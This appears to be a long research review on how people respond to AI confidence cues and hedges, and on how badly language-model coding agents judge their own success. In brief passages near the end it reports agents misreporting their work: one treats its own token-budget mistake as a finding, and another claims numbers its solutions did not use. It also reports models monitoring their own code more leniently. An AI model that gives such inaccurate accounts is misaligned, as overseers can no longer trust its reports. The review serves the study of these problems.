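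On average, participants working alone were right 65% of the time, and the model was right 75% of the time. Participants were less accurate than the model in every confidence band, including the lowest, so overruling it there would not have raised their accuracy. Even if they had been right 65% of the time in that band, where the model was right about 55% of the time, overruling it would have gained them only 10 points on a fifth of the cases, or two points overall. They switched more often in the high bands, but they had rarely disagreed with the model there.

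Zhang and colleagues tried to give some participants an advantage by training a second model without marital status, the most informative fact, and telling these participants that they knew something the model didn't. This made little difference. The second model was still right 83% of the time on a general test, against 84% for the first, so the extra fact probably gave them little advantage.

With 36 people seeing confidence figures and 36 not, the experiment could easily have missed a modest improvement in accuracy. Comparing people with the model within each band is more informative than the null result, because it explains why better-targeted reliance on the model could do so little to improve accuracy.

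### When a useful cue goes unused

A cue can also fail when the person would benefit from it. In *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, Bartlett and McCarley (2017) ran three experiments, each with 36 to 40 participants, who judged whether images made of random dots were mostly blue or mostly orange. An aid that was right 93% of the time gave its answer first. In one experiment it gave only the colour, and in the other two it added a number for the strength of its evidence, as in "Orange 2.14".

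The aid's evidence came from a random-number generator and didn't depend on how hard a particular image was to see, so the independence assumption that failed for Zhang and colleagues held here. The displayed strength was also informative, since under the aid's formula a strength of 0.2 meant about a 65% chance that the aid was right, and 2.14 meant more than 99%.

People were right about 84% of the time alone, which put their threshold at a strength of about 0.55. The strength was below that in roughly 15% of trials, and the aid was right in 69% of those. A person who used their own judgment in those trials and followed the aid in the rest would have been right about 95.5% of the time. With the aid, participants were right about 90% of the time, less often than if they had always followed it.

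The numbers did not help either. The aid raised d′ by 0.48 and 0.58 in the experiments with numbers, and by 0.55 in the experiment without them. Bartlett and McCarley conclude that participants seem to have disregarded the numbers entirely, perhaps to save effort.

Clearer wording alone is unlikely to fix the problem. Participants knew only that a higher number was better, so a value like "2.14" may have meant nothing to most of them. In *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence*, Bartlett and McCarley (2019) tested whether other formats would help on the same task. They tried likelihood ratios, confidence ratings, words, and words combined with a visual display, and performance was similarly poor with all of them.

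What people did instead was move towards the aid's advice, but not far enough. Signal detection theory gives the ideal bias for a decision with equal costs. When advice has a probability *p* of being right, it is

$$c_{\text{ideal}} = \frac{1}{d'}\,\ln\frac{1-p}{p}$$

In the dot experiments, the ideal was about 1.19 in the direction of the aid's answer, and participants averaged between 0.5 and 0.6. The students choosing vehicle plans did something similar. With a d′ of about 1.9, their ideal bias was −0.21 for somewhat confident advice and −1.16 for highly confident advice. Their actual figures were −0.23 and −0.53. They treated the weaker advice almost perfectly and were much too reluctant to accept the stronger advice. (Even ideal use of the labels would have raised their accuracy by only 1.6 points over ideal use of the overall 75% figure.)

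In *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors* (Spain and Bliss, 2009), 41 students looked for enemy targets in simulated radar images. An aid reported 75%, 50% or 25% confidence that a target was present, and those figures were accurate. As the aid's confidence rose, students reported more targets but also raised more false alarms. With poor images, they reported a target in 81% of the empty images at 75% confidence and in 41% at 25% confidence.

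Spain and Bliss describe the false alarms as a drawback of showing confidence. But using the cue well would also increase false alarms somewhat. A person who always reported a target at 75% confidence would be right 75% of the time, despite raising a false alarm on every empty image. The averages in the paper imply that students with poor images were right only about 64% of the time at that level, so they would have done better by following the aid more closely.

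Price also found no benefit from confidence displays in a different kind of decision, choosing a prescription drug plan. The displays ranged from percentages and bars to faces, and none led to better decisions or more trust than having no display.

The rule also requires people to know how reliable their own answers are. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants learned that an AI had been right about 76% of the time. After seeing its answers, they were right in only 50% of cases. The odds that they would adopt a conflicting answer from the AI fell by about 42% for each extra point of confidence in their own first answer. This would make sense if their confidence were accurate, but their scores suggest that many kept answers they should have given up.

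### A user who cannot check the answer

Suppose someone asks a language model to translate a message into a language they can't read, and the model adds that it is unsure about one phrase. Its translations are right 90% of the time without such a hedge and 60% of the time with one. The user's own attempt would almost certainly be wrong, so if the message has to go out now, they should send the translation either way. Even an honest, well-calibrated hedge cannot improve this decision, because it doesn't change what the user should do.

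It becomes useful if the user has something better to do than accept. They could ask a colleague who speaks the language, replace the doubtful phrase with a simpler one or leave it out. These options change the comparison, because *q* is no longer the chance that the user's own guess is right. It is the chance that the best available alternative is right, and the user has to count what that alternative costs in time and effort. (The same comparison, made by the agent, bears on when it should stop and ask.)

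The programmer with the coding agent's patch is in a better position, because they can run the tests. Suppose testing takes 10 minutes and catches any fault, while merging a faulty patch wastes an hour. Testing is worthwhile when the chance of a fault is above 10/60, or about 17%. If half of the agent's patches are 90% likely to be right and half are 60% likely, the programmer should merge the first group and test the second. Testing and faulty merges would then take up an average of 8 minutes per patch, compared with 10 if they tested everything and 15 if they tested nothing. If a faulty patch wasted four hours, they should test every patch, whichever group it was in.

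Information that makes advice easier to check can help more than a confidence label. The vehicle experiment also included a display of how the aid had calculated its scores, which let students see when it had missed something on the map. The display raised d′ from 1.81 to 2.15, while the confidence labels left it unchanged. Students improved because they accepted more correct advice, but they caught no more of the aid's errors. Other explanations helped less. Nine people who saw how much each fact had contributed to the income model's prediction showed no improvement, and in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, explanations made people more confident but no more accurate. The vehicle display probably helped more because students could compare its figures with the map, whereas people shown a list of contributing facts had nothing to compare it with.

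A language model's hedge should improve decisions most when users can look something up, run a test or ask an expert, and least when their only alternative is to guess. When they can only guess, a hedge may still lead them to reject more answers, including right ones. The results of Zhang and colleagues also raise the possibility that users know least about the questions on which a model is unsure. A test suite doesn't share the model's gaps in knowledge, but a web search might, because an obscure fact that the model never learned properly may also be hard to find online.

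## How do people respond when a language model says it is unsure?

People usually accept fewer of a language model's answers when it says it is unsure about some of them. Whether they also make better decisions depends on how easily they can find the answer elsewhere and how often the model is right. In the first large experiment to measure this, people could search the whole internet, and the model was wrong half the time.

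### Hedged answers to medical questions

In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) gave 404 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk eight yes-or-no medical questions that few people could answer from memory. One group worked without AI. The other three groups saw answers from "AI system A", a fictional search engine based on a language model. The answers came from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing in July 2023, and the researchers picked the questions so that four of the eight answers were right. Everyone could consult any source they wanted.

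One of the AI groups saw no hedges. In another, half of the answers opened with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but I would guess" instead of "Yes" or "No". In the third, half opened with an impersonal hedge such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The rest of the text was the same for everyone. The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so hedged answers were right as often as unhedged ones.

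| | No hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer matched the AI's | 80.9% | 74.8%* | 77.6% | 58.4%* |
| Confidence in the AI's answer (1 to 5) | 3.95 | 3.66* | 3.80 | – |
| Correct answers overall | 63.9% | 72.8%* | 67.9% | 74.2%* |
| Correct when the AI was right | 88.5% | 90.2% | 88.7% | 77.9% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 33.0% | 47.8% | 40.1% | 64.7% |

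An asterisk marks a significant difference from the group with no hedges. The last two rows come from an exploratory analysis, and all percentages are estimates from statistical models.

First-person hedges raised people's accuracy by about nine points, and nearly all of the gain came from questions the AI got wrong. By the formula used earlier, d′ rises from about 0.8 to 1.2, so people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones in addition to becoming more suspicious.

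Kim and colleagues placed the hedges at random, so the hedges gave no clue to which answers were wrong. People must have found that information elsewhere, most likely in web searches and in the sources linked from the answers. The effect wasn't confined to the hedged answers. The first-person group was right 74% of the time on answers without a hedge and 76% of the time on answers with one, which isn't a significant difference. Comparing only those two figures would miss the effect, because both are well above the 64% of the group that never saw a hedge. Seeing a few hedges may have made people warier of the AI for the whole session, but the three AI groups didn't differ significantly in the sources they used, so it isn't clear what the extra care consisted of.

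The people without AI did best, at 74%, and were faster than the group that saw no hedges. This fits the rule from the previous section, under which someone who can find the right answer 74% of the time should ignore advice that is right 50% of the time. Almost anything that makes people ignore such poor advice will improve their scores.

### How a hedge would work on a better model

The results within each group give a rough idea of how the same hedges would affect accuracy if the model were usually right. In the first-person group, a hedge lowered people's accuracy by about 4 points when the AI was right (from 93% to 89%) and raised it by about 8 points when the AI was wrong (from 44% to 52%). Impersonal hedges had larger effects, lowering accuracy by 12 points when the AI was right (from 95% to 83%) and raising it by 15 points when the AI was wrong (from 33% to 48%).

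If $L$ is the loss on right answers and $G$ the gain on wrong ones, hedging an answer that has a probability $p$ of being right improves people's decisions on average when

$$(1-p)\,G > p\,L \quad\text{or}\quad p < \frac{G}{G+L}$$

The limit is about 70% for the first-person hedge and about 57% for the impersonal one. On an answer that is 90% likely to be right, the first-person hedge would lower people's accuracy by about 2 points and the impersonal one by about 9.

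These figures are rough, because they come from groups of 92 and 94 people who answered eight questions each. People might also react differently to hedges from a system they had found reliable. Still, the figures suggest that a model shouldn't hedge on answers that are very likely to be right, even if its users can search the web.

### First-person and impersonal hedges

Kim and colleagues conclude that first-person hedges have stronger effects than impersonal ones, but the evidence is weaker than this suggests. Only the first-person group differed significantly from the group without hedges, but when they compared the two hedged groups directly, they found no significant difference in agreement, confidence or accuracy. Within the groups, impersonal hedges had the larger effect on agreement, reducing it from 85% to 71%, which was significant. First-person hedges reduced it from 80% to 73%,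 which was not.

The wording affected people's willingness to use the system, which averaged 2.91 on a five-point scale with first-person hedges, 3.36 with impersonal hedges and 3.25 with none. Their ratings of its trustworthiness barely differed. Of the three AI groups, the first-person group gave the most correct answers but was the least willing to use the system, so a company that chooses its chatbot's wording by customer satisfaction may choose wording that leads users to fewer correct answers.

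The researchers also asked people in the two hedged groups why the AI expressed uncertainty. Of the 186 people, 102 thought it had been unable to answer that particular question, for instance because it had found conflicting information. A few suspected other motives, such as avoiding liability or seeming more human. About 21% of the first-person group blamed the AI's limitations, compared with 7% of the impersonal group. The impersonal group more often blamed conflicting information or a hard question. People who blame the AI have a good reason to look for an answer elsewhere, but those who think the evidence is unclear may not expect to find a better one.

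### Do people prefer a moderate tone?

In 2025, Xu, Song and Lee reported an experiment in which 156 people played Codenames, a game where players work out which words on the table a one-word clue refers to. A simulated language model helped them and expressed a low, medium or high level of uncertainty in words. Medium uncertainty led to higher trust, satisfaction and performance than the other levels, regardless of how accurate the help was.

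Xu and colleagues describe "medium" as "expressed in plain text", so it isn't clear how that advice was worded. If it included no comment on certainty at all, the experiment gives designers a reason to leave such comments out rather than to hedge moderately.

Players' performance improved as well as their satisfaction, so the result reflects more than a pleasant tone. But better performance doesn't show that players used the stated uncertainty to pick out good suggestions. The comparison between groups suggests that each player's partner expressed the same level of uncertainty throughout. If so, its wording couldn't help the player tell good suggestions from bad ones, any more than a constant "70% sure" could. It could only change how readily the player accepted suggestions in general, or make the player more engaged in the game.

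If tone changed only how readily players accepted suggestions, the best tone should also depend on the partner's accuracy, since players do best to accept nearly everything from a very accurate partner and much less from a poor one. Medium uncertainty did best at every level of accuracy, which fits a general preference for that tone somewhat better. Settling the question would require counting separately how often players accepted right and wrong suggestions. Measuring satisfaction can't settle it, as the medical experiment showed.

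### What chatbot users think confidence means

Stating confidence as a percentage avoids the problem of tone, but it can still be unclear what the number means. For *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight chatbot users aged 16 to 29 and showed them mock-ups of a chat about a medicine's side effects. One answer was marked as high confidence and the next as low, and some versions showed these levels as 85% and 30%.

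All eight interviewees wanted to know how confident a chatbot was, but they disagreed about what the confidence number meant. Some took it as the probability that the answer was right, others as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. One thought that high confidence meant the chatbot had already checked the answer, "so I wouldn't need to do that". Several switched between meanings during the interview.

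These meanings lead users to act differently. Suppose a chatbot labels a five-step procedure "85% confident". A user who reads this as a probability might check the whole procedure if a mistake would be serious. A user who reads it as the share of the text that is correct would look for the one bad step, and a user who thinks the chatbot has already done the checking would follow all five. Even perfect calibration protects only the first user, because calibration applies to probabilities and the other two don't read the figure as one.

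Warren and colleagues then surveyed 1,000 American adults who used AI at least once a month. For health and medical advice, 79% said it was important to know when a chatbot was not confident, compared with 59% for everyday information. Yet asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was one of the least common ways they checked its answers. They more often searched online or looked at its sources. They may not believe such ratings, or they may not think to ask. Either way, the survey shows that people like the idea of a confidence cue, which is weak evidence that they would use a real one.

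### One screenshot, before and after the truth

The third part of the study was an experiment with 5,151 American adults, by far the largest experiment discussed here. Each person looked at one screenshot of a chatbot giving a right or wrong answer to a question about a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. The wrong medical answer gave a starting dose of 500 mg twice a day, five times the correct one. Most participants also saw an indicator, such as a "high confidence" or "low confidence" label, a percentage (85% or 30%), icons for sources, or icons combined with a phrase like "Plant experts agree".

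People who saw a high-confidence cue rated the answer's accuracy at 3.77 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.62 for people who saw a low-confidence cue, a difference of about 0.16 standard deviations. A randomly chosen person from the high-confidence group would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen person from the low-confidence group only about 55% of the time.

Whether an answer was right had an equally small effect at this stage. In the same analysis, right answers also averaged 3.77 and wrong ones 3.62. A confidence label therefore changed people's ratings about as much as the difference between a correct dose and a fivefold overdose. The label's effect did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers, so high confidence made wrong answers more believable too.

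Warren and colleagues then revealed whether the answer was right, and people rated the chatbot again. Trust was almost two standard deviations higher after a right answer than after a wrong one. The type of indicator no longer had a significant effect on trust or on people's overall impression of the chatbot.

The comparison of indicator types understates the effect of a confidence cue because it averages the high and low versions of each indicator. A label that raised trust in some answers and lowered it in others could produce the same average trust as no label, just as an operator's trust rating can stay the same while their choices improve. Comparing high with low confidence avoids this problem, and the effect was still small.

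Trust fell by an average of 0.57 points among people who had seen high confidence, compared with 0.41 among people who had seen low confidence. Warren and colleagues suggest that people judge confident errors especially harshly, and one interviewee predicted being "very mad" about such an error. That may be true, but high confidence had also produced more trust to begin with, so people who saw it could have lost more trust and still ended up with the same opinion of the chatbot as everyone else.

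The small effects may also be due to the task. Participants had no decision to make and nothing to gain by reading the indicator closely. Each saw only one screenshot, so they could not learn whether "high confidence" meant the chatbot was likely to be right. Kim and colleagues found clearer effects with a sample less than a tenth as large, but their participants had to commit to an answer eight times. The experiment by Warren and colleagues provides good evidence about first impressions but little about reliance.

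### Track record against stated confidence

An older experiment measured both beliefs and behaviour. Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, had 1,224 people predict whether participants in real speed-dating events would want to see their dates again. For each of 40 cases, they made a prediction, saw a machine-learning model's prediction and confidence, and then gave a final answer. They also rated how likely the model was to be right.

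The researchers varied three things between groups. Some people saw a model whose confidence was between 50% and 80% on every case, and others saw one whose confidence was always between 80% and 100%. At the start, the researchers told some people that the model was 60% accurate and others that it was 90% accurate. Halfway through, some people learned that the model had been right on 55% of the first 20 cases, and others learned that it had been right on 95%.

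Everyone saw the same 20 predictions in the second half, so the groups are easy to compare. The table gives the effect of each factor's higher level, in standard deviations.

| Second half | Higher confidence | Higher stated accuracy | Higher observed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that the prediction was right | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| Switching to the model's prediction after disagreeing | No clear effect | 0.19 | 0.75 |
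| Trust in the model | No clear effect | 0.10 (uncertain) | 0.77 |

Higher confidence made people believe the model's predictions more but did not make them follow the model more. Rechkemmer and Yin suspect that some of the effect on belief is anchoring, in which people start from a number they have just seen. The model's confidence and the participants' ratings were both numbers between 0 and 1, so participants could easily base their ratings on the model's number. A study that only asks people how likely an answer is to be right could therefore find a strong effect of confidence even if confidence doesn't change their decisions.

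The model's record strongly affected people's decisions, which wasn't entirely sensible. People who had just learned that the model scored 55% switched to its predictions less often than people who had learned that it scored 95%. Each score came from only 20 cases, which gives a margin of error of about 20 percentage points either way, and the researchers had picked the cases to produce those scores. In the second half, the model was right on 16 of the 20 cases, while people's own first predictions were right 63% of the time. Following the model was therefore the better policy on average, even for people who had seen the 55% score.

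Each person saw a model that was either always fairly confident or always less so. Because that confidence hardly varied, it gave people little reason to treat one prediction differently from another, so the result doesn't show that they ignore confidence when choosing which predictions to follow. In the income experiment by Zhang and colleagues, each person saw confidence levels from 50% to 100%, and people switched more often when confidence was high. The two levels of observed accuracy were also 40 points apart, while the midpoints of the two confidence ranges were only 25 points apart, so the comparison of effect sizes probably favours observed accuracy somewhat.

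### Users who never find out

In both experiments, learning the truth affected people more than the model's stated confidence did, but many chat users never learn it. Someone who asks about a drug interaction, takes the advice and feels fine doesn't know whether the answer was right or was wrong but harmless. In a survey by Warren and colleagues, 81% of respondents remembered getting false or inaccurate information from a chatbot in the past 30 days, but people can report only the errors they noticed.

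For these users, the relevant effects are the small ones found before people learned the truth. It doesn't matter to them that a confidence label loses its influence afterwards, because they have already acted by then and may never learn the truth. Someone can overrate a chatbot's confidence for months, whereas an operator who overrates a robot's confidence soon sees the robot hit something.

Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, found that people who had no information about a model's performance relied on it partly according to how often its predictions matched their own in cases where they felt confident. This works if their confidence is justified, but if they are sure of something false, they will trust a model that makes the same mistake more than one that is right.

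Users also need feedback to learn how much less reliable hedged answers are. Suppose a chatbot's hedged answers are right 60% of the time and its other answers 90% of the time. A user who checked 20 of each would expect to find 12 and 18 right, a difference large enough to distinguish from chance most of the time. But if one answer in ten has a hedge and the user checks one answer in ten, it takes about 2,000 answers to collect 20 checked hedges. The programmer with the coding agent can learn much faster if they run the tests on every patch. Within a few weeks, they can find out whether patches that come with "I think this fixes the bug" fail more often than the others.

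### Similarities to robot operators

Chat users respond even to cues that carry no information, as Conlon and colleagues' robot operators did. People who saw an impersonal hedge rejected more right answers as well as more wrong ones, much as the students became warier of all "somewhat confident" advice about uninhabited vehicles. Their d′, a measure of how well they told right answers from wrong ones, was about 1.2 on unhedged answers and 0.9 on hedged ones, so the hedge did not help them tell the two apart. As with robots, trust ratings were a poor guide to how well people decided.

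Studies of chatbots have no real counterpart yet to the strongest results for operators, such as fewer stalls among pilots and fewer collisions with the remote robot. The pilots' display reflected how likely the aid was to be right at that moment. Kim and colleagues used hedges that were unrelated to correctness, and Warren and colleagues did not measure decisions. The experiment described earlier in which every hedge fell on a wrong answer comes closest, but its hedges depended on an answer key. An agent has to decide for itself when to hedge, and its hedges are useful only if it can tell when it is likely to fail.

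## How well do language-model agents know when they will fail?

In tests published in February 2026, coding agents predicted at least twice the success rate they achieved, and their estimates barely distinguished the tasks they had solved from the ones they had failed. Two other studies from 2026 made agents' estimates far more realistic on average, but getting an agent to recognise that a particular attempt is going wrong has proved harder.

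### Why a long task is harder to judge than an answer

Suppose a task takes twenty steps, each step has a 98% chance of going right, and one mistake ruins the result. The chance of success is then $0.98^{20}$, or about 67%. At 99% per step, it would be about 82%. An agent that is one percentage point too optimistic about each step is therefore about 15 points too optimistic about the task, though the same error would hardly matter on a quiz question.

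Steps aren't independent in practice, so multiplying their success rates gives only a rough estimate. Mistakes tend to cluster, because one often causes the next. An agent that errs on 2% of steps makes an average of 0.4 mistakes per twenty-step task. If every first mistake led to two more, the same number of mistakes would fall on only about 13% of tasks, and the agent would finish the other 87%. Agents can also notice and undo mistakes. If steps were otherwise independent, an agent that repaired half its mistakes would succeed 82% of the time.

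Clustering also makes confidence late in a task less informative. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, 2026) describes how an early error, such as choosing the wrong tool, can "poison" everything that follows. A coding agent might misread a bug report and then competently edit the wrong file. Each later step is sound given the first one, so an estimate based on the last few steps will be high. Tools add further uncertainty, since a service can fail or return bad data however much the model knows.

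The agent may also misread the results of its own checks. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave leading models tasks from the everyday work of Epoch AI, a research group. In one task, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token budget so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then treated these failures as a key finding about what the models could do, rather than as evidence of its own mistake.

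### Estimates before, during and after the work

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested three models on 100 randomly chosen tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming problems whose solutions change an average of 107 lines across four files. The models were GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, all of which now have successors. The benchmark's tests determined whether each patch worked.

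A separate agent running the same model estimated the chance of success from 0 to 100. Before the work, it could read the task and the code but had no solution to examine. During the work, it saw what the coding agent had done at 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps. Afterwards, it saw the finished patch. In a further version, the researchers told it to look for bugs in the patch before giving a number. The table shows the average estimate, with the AUROC in brackets.

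| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Before the work | 70% (0.62) | 99% (0.53) | 64% (0.64) |
| After 25% of the steps | 67% (0.53) | 87% (0.49) | 58% (0.62) |
| After 50% | 63% (0.51) | 80% (0.64) | 37% (0.52) |
| After 75% | 47% (0.53) | 67% (0.64) | 17% (0.52) |
| Finished patch | 73% (0.58) | 77% (0.51) | 61% (0.55) |
| Finished patch, looking for bugs | 61% (0.55) | 62% (0.57) | 47% (0.64) |

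The ordinary estimates for finished patches were 34 to 55 percentage points too high on average. Of the patches that failed, 72% had an estimate of at least 70%, so a programmer who merged every patch at or above that threshold would have merged most of the faulty ones. Replacing the estimates with lower numbers could correct the averages, but the estimates were barely better than chance at separating working patches from faulty ones, with AUROCs of 0.51 to 0.58.

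All three models' estimates separated successes from failures slightly better before the work than after it. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch reassures the reviewer. On a task about a web browser's dark mode, the agent that had not seen a patch put the chance of success at 45%, on the grounds that the right setting probably couldn't be found without an outside reference. The agent that saw the patch judged the logic sound and gave 82%, but the patch failed.

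The explanation is reasonable, but the evidence for it is thin. With only 22 to 35 successes per model, the AUROCs are imprecise. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the 95% interval runs from 0.50 to 0.75 before the work and from 0.46 to 0.70 after it. The three models worked on the same 100 tasks, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between three separate experiments would be.

The estimates fell during the work, which the paper calls "cold feet", and they fell in both successful and failed attempts. Claude's average was 17% after three quarters of the steps, below its real success rate, and 61% once there was a finished patch to look at. The estimates depended far more on when the researchers asked than on whether the attempt would succeed. Claude's confidence dropped slightly more in successful attempts (46 points) than in failed ones (38), so a user who stopped the runs with the steepest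 drops would have done slightly worse than one who stopped runs at random. Gemini's estimates became more informative from the halfway point, though with only 22 successes that could be luck.

Asking several models wouldn't have helped much. If an estimate above 50% counts as a prediction of success, all three models made the same prediction on 87% of the tasks before starting them, and only 13% of those shared predictions were correct.

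The experiment probably made the agents look worse than they would in use, because the estimating agent could read files but couldn't run any code. An agent that can run the tests has better evidence. The results apply most directly to an agent like the one in the opening example, which noted, "I could not run the tests."

### Looking for bugs

Telling the reviewer to look for bugs lowered its estimates by 12 to 15 points. In one case, a patch added a missing identifier to a library catalogue's search. The change looked small and sensible, and the ordinary reviewer gave it 85%. The reviewer looking for bugs traced the data further, correctly found that a later function would still leave the identifier out, and gave 25%.

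The instruction's average effect, though, varied between models. GPT-5.2-Codex lowered its estimates by 11 points for patches that worked and 12 points for patches that didn't. As with the person in the earlier example, the model's bias changed while its sensitivity stayed about the same. The bug hunt's extra work had no advantage over simple arithmetic. Kaddour and colleagues found that relabelling the model's ordinary estimates gave an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug hunt.

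Claude lowered its estimates by 16 points for faulty patches and 8 for good ones, and Gemini lowered its by 18 and 5. The difference between faulty and good patches was not statistically significant for either model, but if it is real, the bug hunt gave both some ability to find failures. The bug hunt cost about twice as much, $0.52 per patch instead of $0.23, but that is trivial compared with an hour lost on a faulty merge, so it is probably worth trying even on this evidence.

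### Do models favour their own work?

Kaddour and colleagues tested whether the agents were overconfident because they were reviewing their own model's work. They had GPT and Gemini review each other's patches on 25 tasks, and both were overconfident about the other model's patches too. GPT put the chance of success at 74% for its own patches and 51% for Gemini's. Gemini put it at 72% for its own and 91% for GPT's. Both models rated GPT's patches about 20 points higher, as expected, because GPT's patches worked more often across the full set of tasks.

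This test may understate the problem, because the reviewer was a fresh agent looking at a patch. In ordinary use, the agent that did the work writes the note at the end of the same session. In an experiment reported in a forum post, *Self attribution bias when AI monitors go easy on themselves*, models judged whether code was correct with an AUROC of 0.99 for code from elsewhere and 0.89 for code they had just written. Both figures are much better than those for SWE-bench Pro, presumably because the code was easier to judge, but the lower figure for a model's own code suggests that a second agent should review the work.

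### Newer models

Newer models still often fall short on realistic work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that when Epoch AI repeated its workplace test in November, none of six models met the standard it expects of its employees.

Current models do worst on the tasks where success is hardest to define. An agent cannot, for example, use a test suite to check whether it has misread its results. In Epoch's October test, six models had one attempt at each of 11 tasks, with no human help. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, say that the best models handled coding and data analysis well but fell short on designing experiments and interpreting results.

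Failures may also be getting harder to notice. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that weaker models miss files or produce unusable results, while stronger ones meet the obvious requirements but miss details that appear only when several sources are combined. The best model on that benchmark, Claude Fable 5, fully solved just 3% of the tasks. An agent's own account of its work may not reveal such gaps. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a tentative forum post, describes solutions that used different numbers from the ones the model claimed.

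Success rates on programming tasks have risen quickly. LeoDex's *Claude Fable 5 tops Epoch Index, dominates SWE-Bench Pro vs GPT-5.5* gives Claude Fable 5 a score of 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro in June 2026, under a different set-up from that of Kaddour and colleagues. An agent with that success rate could keep predicting 77%, as Gemini 3 Pro did, and be almost perfectly calibrated on average without being any better at spotting its failures. A shrinking gap between predicted and actual success is therefore weak evidence that newer agents are better at predicting their own failures, and a rising AUROC would be stronger evidence.

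### Estimating success from the record of the work

One remedy is to stop asking the agent and calculate an estimate from the record of what it did. Zhang, Xiong and Wu do this in several steps:

1. They let an agent work on a set of tasks and record the probability the model gave to each token it wrote, at every step.
2. They reduce each record to 48 numbers. Some describe how confidence changes from step to step and others how much it fluctuates within a step. The rest cover the first and last steps, and the length of the run.
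3. A language model marks each result as right or wrong. Its marks agreed with human experts' in 90% to 95% of the cases they checked.
4. They fit a logistic regression, which gives each of the 48 numbers a weight, adds them up and converts the total to a probability between 0 and 1. One version drops the numbers that contribute little.
5. For a new run, the program computes the 48 numbers and returns a probability of success.

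The paper uses a simple model because labelled agent runs are expensive. When trained on 100 to 400 runs, this model was more accurate and more stable than neural networks.

The table compares the reduced version with the agents' own stated confidence on three sets of questions that the agents could use tools to answer.

| | ECE, stated | ECE, from the record | AUROC, stated | AUROC, from the record |
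|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (facts) | 0.121 | 0.068 | 0.655 | 0.752 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 0.454 | 0.102 | 0.593 | 0.706 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions) | 0.656 | 0.031 | 0.614 | 0.644 |

On the hardest set, the calibration error almost disappeared, but discrimination hardly improved. The program had apparently learned how rarely the agent succeeded there, but little about which questions it would get right. On the other two sets, discrimination improved more, by about 0.1.

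The method works less well on tasks unlike those it was trained on. A version trained on the factual questions in SimpleQA did fine on another set of factual questions, but on GPQA its ECE was 0.304, three times that of a version trained on GPQA itself. A version trained on multiple-choice questions had an ECE of 0.504 on Humanity's Last Exam, although its AUROC there, 0.645, was as good as that of the version trained on the exam. It ranked the runs equally well but misestimated the success rate, an error that is easy to correct with a few dozen results from the new task.

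Zhang, Xiong and Wu also trained a general version on seven sets of questions and tested it on GAIA, a benchmark of open-ended tasks that require planning and tools. Its ECE was better than that of a version trained on GAIA (0.118 against 0.142), but its AUROC was worse (0.647 against 0.686). GAIA is the only one of their eight benchmarks that resembles the programmer's situation. The method needs token probabilities, which most deployed models don't expose, so for now it is more useful to the companies that run the models than to their customers.

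### Training an agent on how its tasks turned out

The other remedy changes the agent by rewarding it for stating a confidence that matches the outcome. This requires a proper scoring rule, under which a forecaster gets the best average score by stating the true probability. If the rule is strictly proper, any other answer scores worse on average.

Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, uses the Brier reward. If $c$ is the stated confidence and $Y$ is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the reward is

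$$r = 1 - (c - Y)^2$$

When the true chance of success is $p$, the average reward is

$$1 - p(1-p) - (c-p)^2$$

and only the last term depends on what the agent states. With a 30% chance of success, stating 30% earns 0.79 on average, stating 90% earns 0.43 and stating 0% earns 0.70. A rule that looks just as reasonable, $1 - |c - Y|$, isn't proper. It would pay 0.58 for the honest 30% and 0.70 for 0%, so it would teach the agent to exaggerate.

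The agent was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, playing ALFWorld, a text game of household tasks. At every step it wrote an action and a number from 0 to 100 for its confidence that the whole attempt would succeed. It made six attempts at each task. The Brier reward scored the confidence stated at each step against the attempt's final result, success or failure. The training method compared each attempt's result and confidence scores with the average for the six and made better-than-average behaviour more likely. Hathidara repeated this for 120 rounds of four tasks each and tried four versions of the reward, each with a small extra term that discouraged extreme or uniform numbers.

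Expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, and the agent still solved about 20% of tasks. A control version, rewarded only for writing its confidence in the right format, didn't improve.

Most of the fall in ECE came from the agents learning how often attempts fail. Their average confidence dropped from 48% to between 8% and 16%. Only 5.7% of all steps belonged to successful attempts, because failed attempts go on for longer. An agent that wrote "5.7%" at every step would have had an ECE of about zero and an average squared error of 0.054. The trained agents' average squared errors were between 0.044 and 0.054, so the best agent was moderately better than this constant and the worst was no better.

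Discrimination did improve somewhat. Over the first three steps, AUROC rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. Among the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence, the share that led to success rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%.

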